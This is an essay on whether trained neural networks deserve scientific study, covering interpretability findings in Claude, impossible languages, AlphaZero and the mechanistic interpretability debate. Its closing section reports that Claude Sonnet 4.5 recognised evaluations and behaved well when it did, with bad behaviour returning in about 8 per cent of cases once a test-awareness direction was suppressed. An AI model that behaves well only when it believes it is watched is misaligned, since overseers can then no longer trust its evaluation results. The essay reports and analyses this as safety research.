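Anthropic's researchers tested a much more ambitious comparison in July 2026. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised processors that work without our awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all draw on. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

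*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a search for something similar, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers began with representations that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a slight change to the activations $h$ at one position $t$ would alter the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 passages of text:

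$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a set of activations by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that converts the last layer into word scores, gives a list of words that those activations tend to make the model say at some point. The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from the model's use of that word in one passage. The researchers call the resulting part of the network's activity the J-space. It typically holds about 25 word-directions at a time and never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer.

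The researchers' definition of the J-space guaranteed that it would be related to what the model says, but it was less predictable that the model would also reason with it. When the researchers asked the model to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-space contained "spider", though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended new answer for 70 per cent of 50 similar questions.

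Routine processing seemed to continue without the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across a wide range of layers. The model's accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, but it could still judge whether a review was positive or negative. Its performance on mathematical problems suffered less when it could write out its working, presumably because it had less to keep in the J-space.

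To test whether directions outside the J-space would work equally well, the researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside carried only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside.

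In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare these results with the brain. They developed the neural version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, and they discussed the experiments with an Anthropic researcher while the paper was still changing, so they are well informed but not detached.

| | The brain, on their theory | Claude |
|---|---|---|
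| Use | Report and flexible reasoning | Report and flexible reasoning, in the tasks tested |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing | A sharp switch between two readings of an ambiguous input |
| Capacity | Three or four items in working memory | About 25 word-directions, perhaps six distinct ideas |
| Location | Specialised neurons with long connections | Directions spread across ordinary units |
| Persistence | Signals loop back and sustain themselves | No loop within a single pass through the layers |

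If the similarity in use holds up, it shows that a system doesn't need signals that loop back in order to keep some information available for reasoning and handle the rest automatically, since Claude answers the spider question in one pass. Loops may still be important in brains, which have far fewer successive stages than a large network and may need to reuse those stages.

Claude does something comparable to spreading conscious contents over ordinary neurons. This suggests a hypothesis about the brain, but only experiments on brains can confirm it. Dehaene and Naccache think the brain probably has specialised cells for conscious contents, but they propose looking for overlapping patterns in recordings from the prefrontal cortex.

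The results also leave open whether Claude has experiences, and Anthropic's researchers take no position on it. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, but they urge caution, partly because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. People who think consciousness depends on biology will regard even a perfect match in organisation as irrelevant.

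The paper suggests that learning systems converge on this organisation when they face the right pressures. If so, a workspace could be a kind that includes both brains and networks, as Stinson's argument requires. But Claude is not a fully independent case, because it learned from the writing of humans, who according to the theory already have a workspace. A network that learned only from protein sequences or weather records would be a better test. Almost all the evidence also comes from one company's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

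### Languages that nobody speaks

Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that children are born with constraints on what a language can be. For example, no known language negates a sentence by inserting a word after the third word, whatever the third word is. Grammatical rules seem to refer to units such as verbs and phrases, not to a word's numerical position. In the *New York Times* in 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull used this idea to argue against language models.

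1. An account of human language must explain why people can learn some languages and not others.
2. Language models learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones.
3. So language models can tell us nothing about human language.

The conclusion is too strong even if both premises are true. A network that learned English grammar and impossible grammars equally well would still show that a learner can get English grammar from text without constraints that rule out the impossible ones. But it would be a poor stand-in for a child, and many linguists want to understand how children learn language.

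Some early evidence supported premise 2. In 2020 Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks, an older type, could learn to match singular and plural verbs to their subjects even in sentence structures that no natural language has. As Ladyman and Nefdt recount, Moro and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models fail to distinguish possible from impossible languages, and Kallini and colleagues disputed this in 2024.

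Julie Kallini and colleagues altered about 100 million words of English, roughly as many as a child hears by early adolescence, to make about a dozen impossible languages, and trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on each. They scrambled the words of every sentence in some languages and reversed part or all of each sentence in others. In the subtlest ones, they placed the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words (or four tokens) after the verb. "She walks to the old school" would become "She walk to the old school S".

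The networks learned English, or the version closest to it, better than the altered versions. They did worst when the order was random, but that result says little about the networks, since nobody can fully predict a random order. The results for fixed scrambles are more informative. The total loss on a sentence is

$$-\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) = -\log P(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$th token. If a scramble can be exactly undone, each scrambled sentence is as probable as the original, so a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on both. A network that does worse on the scrambled text must therefore find that order harder to learn.

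So premise 2 is false of GPT-2 if it means the network learns everything equally well. But this doesn't show that GPT-2 has the constraints Chomsky attributes to children. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment with verb markers never compared a rule that counts words with a rule based on phrases. In the version meant to represent a possible language, the marker came immediately after the verb, so the network may simply be better at connecting nearby words.

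Later studies on more languages had mixed results. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested 12 languages from four families. GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than its impossible counterparts, but it learned some impossible versions of one language more easily than some other real languages. They also put words such as "these", "three" and "old" around a noun in orders that occur in the world's languages and orders that don't. The network's loss did not separate the two groups, but a test of how well it generalised did. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider set of alterations and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

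On balance, small transformers seem to have weak learning biases that partly overlap with human ones. If human languages tend to keep related words close together, and a learner with no built-in grammar learns such languages more easily, then we might not need an innate grammar to explain that tendency.

People can also learn some "impossible" language rules. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules based on counting words. The volunteers learned both types, but activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, increased only as they learned the real rules. A fair comparison with networks should therefore examine how each learner handles the rules, which researchers have studied much less than learning speed.

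### Whose language?

Grindrod accepts that language models are poor stand-ins for a speaker's mind, but proposes using them to study a language such as English as a set of conventions that a community shares, which linguists can also study. These conventions show up in what people say and write, so an enormous record of writing by many people is good evidence about them. A network that learns to predict such writing has to track the conventions, along with much else. No child learns from hundreds of billions of tokens, as these networks do, but that difference doesn't matter for studying shared conventions.

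Chomsky thinks public languages are too arbitrary to study, because politics largely decides where one ends and another begins. Some German dialects are very close to Dutch dialects but unintelligible to speakers of other German dialects. Grindrod replies that an economist who studies wages in the north of England also has to decide where the north ends, and the study can still be scientific. That seems right, and it counts against the sceptic's first premise as well as against Chomsky, since English could be worth studying without being a natural kind.

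Identifying which parts of a network correspond to which conventions is harder. Grindrod describes a finding by Christopher Manning and colleagues that a simple transformation of a network's activations recovers which words in a sentence depend on which others. But a network also contains things that correspond to nothing in English, such as the heads that put spare weight on the first position. Grindrod suggests comparing networks. If several handle a convention equally well and in the same way but differ in some part of their structure, that part probably doesn't represent the convention. So linguists have their own reason to care how similar separately trained networks are.

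Psychologists have a more practical reason to use networks as stand-ins. In *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, Trott notes that vision researchers can record from single neurons in a rat, but no rat has anything like human language. Language models are the only nonhuman systems that handle language and have parts researchers can inspect or disable.

Trott thinks such models can help with two questions. One is how much of people's linguistic behaviour they could have learned from language alone. If a network without a body matches people on some task, language alone is enough to learn that task, although people may in fact rely on their senses. The network's lack of a body is an advantage here, because researchers can use it to estimate what a body adds. Training on people's ratings of its answers is a drawback, because the network is then no longer learning from text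 alone.

The other question is which distinctions a language user makes first, for example whether someone distinguishes the two meanings of "bank" before or after distinguishing nouns from verbs. A researcher can find the layer at which a network makes each distinction. But this is useful for psychology only if people make them in a similar order, and that has to be tested on people. Trott adds that psychologists already rely heavily on one unrepresentative "model organism", the university undergraduate. The comparison slightly overstates the case for networks, because undergraduates have human brains and networks don't.

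### Libraries, markets and electricity

All these proposals treat a network as something like a mind or a speaker. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans call this a mistake in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They think a large model is more like a library, a market or a bureaucracy, all of which let people use information that others have gathered, usually in a simplified form.

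A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of people know and want. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if none of them has heard of the mine. Yet nobody would study a price as an organism. On this view, someone who asks a language model for advice is consulting a summary of what many people have written, and research should concentrate on how that summary affects society, such as whether it makes writing more uniform or changes who gets paid for it.

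This version of the view that networks are tools is more persuasive than the sceptic's because it explains why a tool can seem so much like a person. But it doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion, since economists and sociologists study markets and bureaucracies scientifically even though humans made them. Farrell and colleagues want social scientists to work with computer scientists on large models for the same reason. Their proposal partly resembles the study of machine behaviour, though they are more interested in institutions than in machines as actors.

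The sceptic could answer that this is a science of society, and that the inside of the network remains a matter for engineers. I would be surprised if the two could be kept apart, since economists likewise need to know how a market works to know what its prices leave out.

Whether a language model reproduces a minority opinion or replaces it with a common one depends partly on how the network stores and combines what it has learned. Someone who wants to know what the model leaves out may have to examine its internal workings.

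Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a related view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their large effects because people first had to reorganise their work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is a separate species or a superintelligence in the making, and say that people can and should keep control of it, as they do of other technologies.

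Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology is a forecast about the speed of change and advice about policy. People can dispute both without settling whether networks deserve scientific study. Electricity, for example, is a normal technology and also a large part of physics. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, research on how organisations adopt AI may be more urgent than research on the circuits inside networks. That would be a reason to spend research money differently, but it wouldn't show whether there is anything to discover in those circuits.

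### Why not study the text?

The linguist Csaba Veres has proposed calling language models "corpus models", after the collections of text they learn from, and the writer Ted Chiang has compared ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the web. If a language model is an imperfect summary of human writing, a researcher who wants to learn about English might do better to study the writing directly.

Grindrod replies that developers do not want a network to copy its training text perfectly. They test it on passages it has not learned from, and they treat it as a fault if its predictions there get worse while its predictions on the training text improve. Ladyman and Nefdt add that the training text is a sample of everything people write. A network that predicts new writing well has captured something about the whole, though it will also have picked up any bias in the sample.

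These replies show that a network can be more than a copy, but the objection is still partly right. A researcher who wants to know how often people use a construction should count its occurrences in a collection of text. A network can help her by suggesting a pattern that nobody had noticed, but she should check that the pattern occurs in people's writing before she attributes it to English.

The objection fails for questions about how the network works. A person could read all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's training data without finding the two paths it uses to add. The clock and pizza networks learn from the same table of sums but use different methods, so the difference can't come from the data.

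Researchers can work out what a finding is about by changing either the architecture or the text and keeping the other the same. Any result that changes with the architecture depends at least partly on the network. Kallini and colleagues altered the text instead, which can show what depends on the language.

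## What explaining a network is worth

Most truths about a network are not worth knowing. A large language model has billions of weights, each with an exact value that nobody chose, but a list of those values would not be worth reading. So a sceptic can accept that researchers make real discoveries about networks, and even that some of these hold for other networks, and still ask why anyone should want them.

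### What makes a truth worth having

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that truths are significant only in relation to people's questions. Brown (2010) explains the argument in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, starting with Kitcher's comparison to maps. A hiker needs a map that shows hills, a commuter needs the order of the stations, and someone following an election needs to see how each district voted. Each map leaves out nearly everything on the other two. Kitcher denies that anyone could make an ideal atlas for every purpose, because only the territory contains enough information, and the territory is not a map. He thinks scientists have to select in the same way, and that a group's interests and history determine which truths are significant for it.

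Kitcher questions the common view that science has an aim of its own, such as finding the laws of nature, and that a truth is significant if it serves that aim. He asks why achieving the aim would be valuable. If the answer is that it would be useful or would satisfy our curiosity, then significance still depends on human interests. He also doesn't think that the most fundamental account is always the best. The chemistry of every conception would not explain why parents have roughly equal numbers of boys and girls, but natural selection does. When one sex is rarer, its members have more children on average, so parents who produce that sex have more grandchildren, and the numbers even out.

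The French mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested a less personal measure in *Science and Method* (1908). He thought the facts most worth having were those likely to recur. If there were billions of chemical elements, all equally common, almost every pebble would be made of a new substance, and what we learned from one wouldn't help us with the next. Poincaré's measure makes it more reasonable to hold that only natural kinds merit science in their own right, because facts about natural kinds do recur. But a fact can matter without recurring. People still want to know about the asteroid impact that killed off most of the dinosaurs, though it happened only once.

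The view most opposed to Kitcher's is that some objects merit study whatever anyone's interests are. Aristotle comes close to it in *Parts of Animals*, where he tells his students not to recoil from the humbler animals, because there is something wonderful in everything natural. He finds it wonderful that an animal's parts fit a purpose and have not come together by chance. Although Aristotle had a low opinion of the products of craft, a trained network seems to meet this condition, since its parts fit its task and nobody arranged them. But a defender has to explain why that kind of order deserves attention and the arrangement of pebbles on a beach does not, which is hard to do without mentioning what people find beautiful or puzzling.

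The sceptic's argument fails on either view. A truth can be worth knowing for its own sake even if its worth depends on us, just as music can be worth hearing for its own sake although it would be worth nothing without listeners. Kitcher allows for such truths. He draws the research in a field as a diagram, in which arrows show how one question makes another significant. All of this significance comes originally from practical needs or natural curiosity. For example, many attention heads put their weight on the first position in a text. This matters to engineers who want chatbots to handle long conversations efficiently, and to anyone who wonders how transformers process language, whether or not networks are a natural kind.

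Brown thinks Kitcher relies too heavily on curiosity. To explain why satisfying it is valuable, Kitcher can only appeal to "healthy curiosity", the sort we expect of people who are neither dull nor obsessed with trifles. A sceptic could call an interest in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 an obsession with a trifle. Brown prefers an idea from the American pragmatists C. S. Peirce and John Dewey, that inquiry is important when it responds to a genuine problem in a concrete situation. A company that depends on a system whose answers it can't explain has a genuine problem, whether or not anyone there is curious. Such problems give research on networks a firmer basis than curiosity does, though the sceptic will point out that they are engineering problems.

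### Four reasons to want an explanation

An explanation of a network could be valuable for at least four reasons. It could reveal a general principle, help us understand one important object, make the network easier to predict or repair, or give us some of what the network has learned about its subject.

The search for general principles depends most on natural kinds, because a principle has to hold for networks that nobody has examined yet. The kind could be the trained network, but it could also be a circuit, such as the induction head, or the training process, which learning mechanics mainly describes. Sometimes a single network can support a general conclusion. For example, a network that learns grammar from text alone shows that this is possible.

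An important object is worth understanding even if nothing else resembles it. Geologists want to know why the Atlantic is widening, although nobody has found another planet with moving plates like the Earth's. Virologists may spend years on one strain. In 2005, researchers used genetic material from preserved tissue to rebuild the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. They wanted to know what had made it so deadly. The original strain was still important long after it stopped circulating, although one reason to study it was to prepare for later strains.

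Geologists rely on natural kinds, such as quartz, when they explain the Earth. A researcher who explains a single network similarly needs features that recur from one prompt to the next, because otherwise she could only list what the network did each time. But those features only have to recur within that network. How much the explanation is worth then depends on how much the network matters. Unlike a small network that a student trained for a class exercise, a popular language model may matter a great deal, because millions of people use copies of the same weights, and all the copies share the same quirks.

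The sceptic already accepts that explanations can help people repair things, and repair doesn't require a natural kind either. There is only one Hubble Space Telescope. When its first pictures turned out blurred in 1990, engineers worked out that the main mirror was slightly too flat at the edge, and in 1993 astronauts fitted optics that corrected the error. Predictions about networks that don't exist yet require more. A safety researcher who tests a method on today's models, hoping it will work on next year's, is relying on a projectible property.

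The knowledge a network acquires is usually about something other than networks, such as chess or proteins. Its value therefore depends on whether it is correct and whether people can extract it, not on whether networks form a natural kind.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search that tries out possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have, and tried to teach those ideas to some of the world's best players.

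They represented a concept as a direction among the network's activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers $v$, with few entries other than zero, such that

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every move $t$. Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations in the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ for those in a rejected one. The direction $v$ therefore corresponds to something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.

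The researchers discarded most of these directions. To find teachable concepts, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they compared each direction with patterns in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better, which removed 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

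Four grandmasters took part, three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

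| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. For one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the four new ones. In one of the early puzzles, this player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where Black would be tempted to chase it with a pawn, then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work a few moves later.

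The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The puzzles varied in difficulty, so the later ones may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also describe no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. They did make that comparison with a student network, which improved much less on a concept when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves without becoming better at chess.

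It is also unclear how much the researchers' look inside the network helped the grandmasters. The researchers used the activations to choose the puzzles, then showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's moves and calculations without explaining any concept in words. By 2019, the chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already drawn lessons from AlphaZero's games alone, such as its habit of advancing the pawns at the edge of the board. One could test what the activations add by comparing these puzzles with ones an expert chose by reading the games.

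Philosophers disagree about whether people must understand a network before they can learn from it. Emily Sullivan argues that they often need not, and that the main limit is how much evidence connects what the network does with the thing we want to understand. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if nobody knows how it works. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that this is true only in a weak sense of "understanding". If understanding something means being able to explain it, our ignorance of networks does limit what we can understand with them.

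Räz and Beisbart seem to be right about moles. A doctor can learn from the network that a mole is probably cancerous, but not which aspects of its appearance matter. Chess is a better case for Sullivan, because a grandmaster who sees AlphaZero's moves can often work out the reasons for them on the board. So people need to understand a network most when they can't work out the reasons from its outputs.

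### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Even if explanations of large networks would be valuable, researchers may not be able to find them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). His company sells language models and hopes to make money from interpretability too. He wants something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal most of a model's faults before anyone relied on it, and he expects this to be possible within five to ten years. Anthropic aims to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Its researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

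Amodei thinks these systems will be so central to the economy and to national security that it is "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how they work. That argument rests on how much an individual model matters, so it doesn't depend on networks being a natural kind. His medical comparison, however, does depend on something like that, because a radiologist recognises a tumour by knowing what healthy organs look like in other people. If every model had a different internal arrangement, each scan would be like the first one ever made, and faults would be much harder to recognise.

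*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) responded the next month that a large model is a complex system, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following every molecule. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what they do, the model would probably not need to be so large. A summary can cover the common cases but leaves out rare ones, and the risks are often in the rare ones.

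Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. One popular method highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers replaced whole layers of the network with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

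Like Lillicrap and Kording's argument, the point about length counts against a complete explanation of a network, but not against an explanation of one behaviour. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a researcher who has explained 99 behaviours may have missed the dangerous one. But none of this supports the sceptic, because Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend three sciences as examples (meteorology, biology and psychology) and assume that networks have higher-level regularities worth finding.

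Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that explaining a mechanism doesn't require starting from its smallest parts. Biologists explain the mechanisms of ecosystems, organs and cells, and none of these levels is more mechanistic than the others. They also argue that a network has no single true set of parts, and that the best way to divide it up depends on whether we want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They think philosophers can help with questions that experiments alone can't settle, such as what a system must be like to be capable of lying. They also point out that researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input and for the part of the network that represents it, although finding which properties a network represents is a different task from finding where it represents them.

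Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that what counts as a good explanation depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. They therefore compare interpretability to climate science and public health rather than to theoretical physics.

This is close to Kitcher's point about maps. But Williams and colleagues go too far when they suggest judging a way of dividing a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention rather than by how well it matches the network's real structure. A map of an underground railway can ignore distances, but it has to show the stations in the right order. If one way of dividing a network lets researchers predict the effects of many new interventions, that is probably because it captures some of the network's real structure.

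In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete explanations. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, describes the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He and his colleagues had earlier worked out how the adding network uses rotations. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that its members were disappointed by the progress of ambitious research, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from the resulting features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this turned out to be mostly false.

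The team now recommends checking research against "proxy tasks", problems with today's models that stand in for problems with later ones. It still allows researchers to explore out of curiosity, but suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would test their findings. Its members want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they say basic science without clear milestones feels like "fumbling in the dark".

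This approach assumes more about networks than the sceptic's view that explaining them has only engineering value. A proxy task is useful only if methods that work on today's models also work on later ones, so Google DeepMind is also relying on projectible properties. The team acknowledges the risk that methods won't carry over. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and still miss a model that deceives more carefully.

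A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, criticises researchers who keep the field's tools but judge success by a chosen measure. It describes the older approach as a bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify beforehand.

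The objection is right about Newton and Darwin, but much curiosity-driven research leads nowhere, and its funders can't tell in advance which projects those will be. The DeepMind team describes ambitious research as one bet among several and doesn't say it should stop. Anthropic's search for a workspace in Claude suggests that the bet is still worth making. The search tested a general hypothesis about how the model reasons and found some support for it, although it left most of the model's activity unexplained.

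Most of this research assumes that people could understand an explanation if they found one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class, given enough time and aids such as external memory and good explanations. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The physicist David Deutsch similarly holds that people can understand anything that any other explainer can, much as any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs. The alternative to explanatory optimism is that networks depend heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could ever explain to us.

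Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true. They also leave it to others to define the class, so nobody can test the strong form yet. The AlphaZero study supports the principle only slightly, because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn. Their results therefore can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts a grandmaster would be unable to learn. The principle applies to any system that contains knowledge of how things work, not just to networks. If the principle is false, people will learn less from networks than they hoped, but engineers can still use partial explanations to predict how networks will behave and to repair them.

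### One finding about one model

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its usual tests for bad behaviour. Google DeepMind recounts that the rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore looked for a direction among the activations that corresponded to being in a test. In the simplest version of this method, researchers give a model one prompt that looks like a test and a similar one that does not, and record the activations for each. They then subtract the difference from the model's activations in later tasks:

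$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here $h$ is the original activations, $h'$ is the altered activations, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. With that direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in roughly 8 per cent of cases. So the model apparently had an internal representation of being tested, and its perfect score depended partly on that representation.

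This finding is worth little as a general principle until researchers know whether it holds for other models. It would be worth much more if separately trained models had a similar direction and subtracting it had the same effect. Researchers have also deliberately trained open models to recognise tests, which makes the behaviour easier to study but can't show that ordinary training tends to produce it. Only the finding's value as a general principle depends on whether language models are a natural kind with respect to this property.

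The finding is worth more as knowledge about one consequential model, and that value would be the same if Sonnet 4.5 were the only model like this. Anthropic was about to release it to the public, and people who rely on a model have good reason to care whether it behaves well only when it seems to be in a test. The finding will become less valuable in this way as people stop using Sonnet 4.5, although it might still interest a historian of AI.

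The finding was most valuable for safety, because it gave Anthropic a reason not to trust a perfect score. The researchers did not need a full explanation of the network for this, or any assumption about natural kinds. But the 8 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Altering a network's activations can also have side effects, so the alteration itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour. Researchers could check this by subtracting random directions of the same size and seeing whether the model behaves equally badly. The finding also identifies a problem but does not fix it, since subtracting the direction during a test does not change the weights.

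So far, the finding has taught people little of what the model learned. Sonnet 4.5 must have learned some signs that distinguish an invented scenario from a real request, but the direction doesn't show what they are. If researchers could identify them, they would know which details make their tests look artificial and could write more realistic tests.
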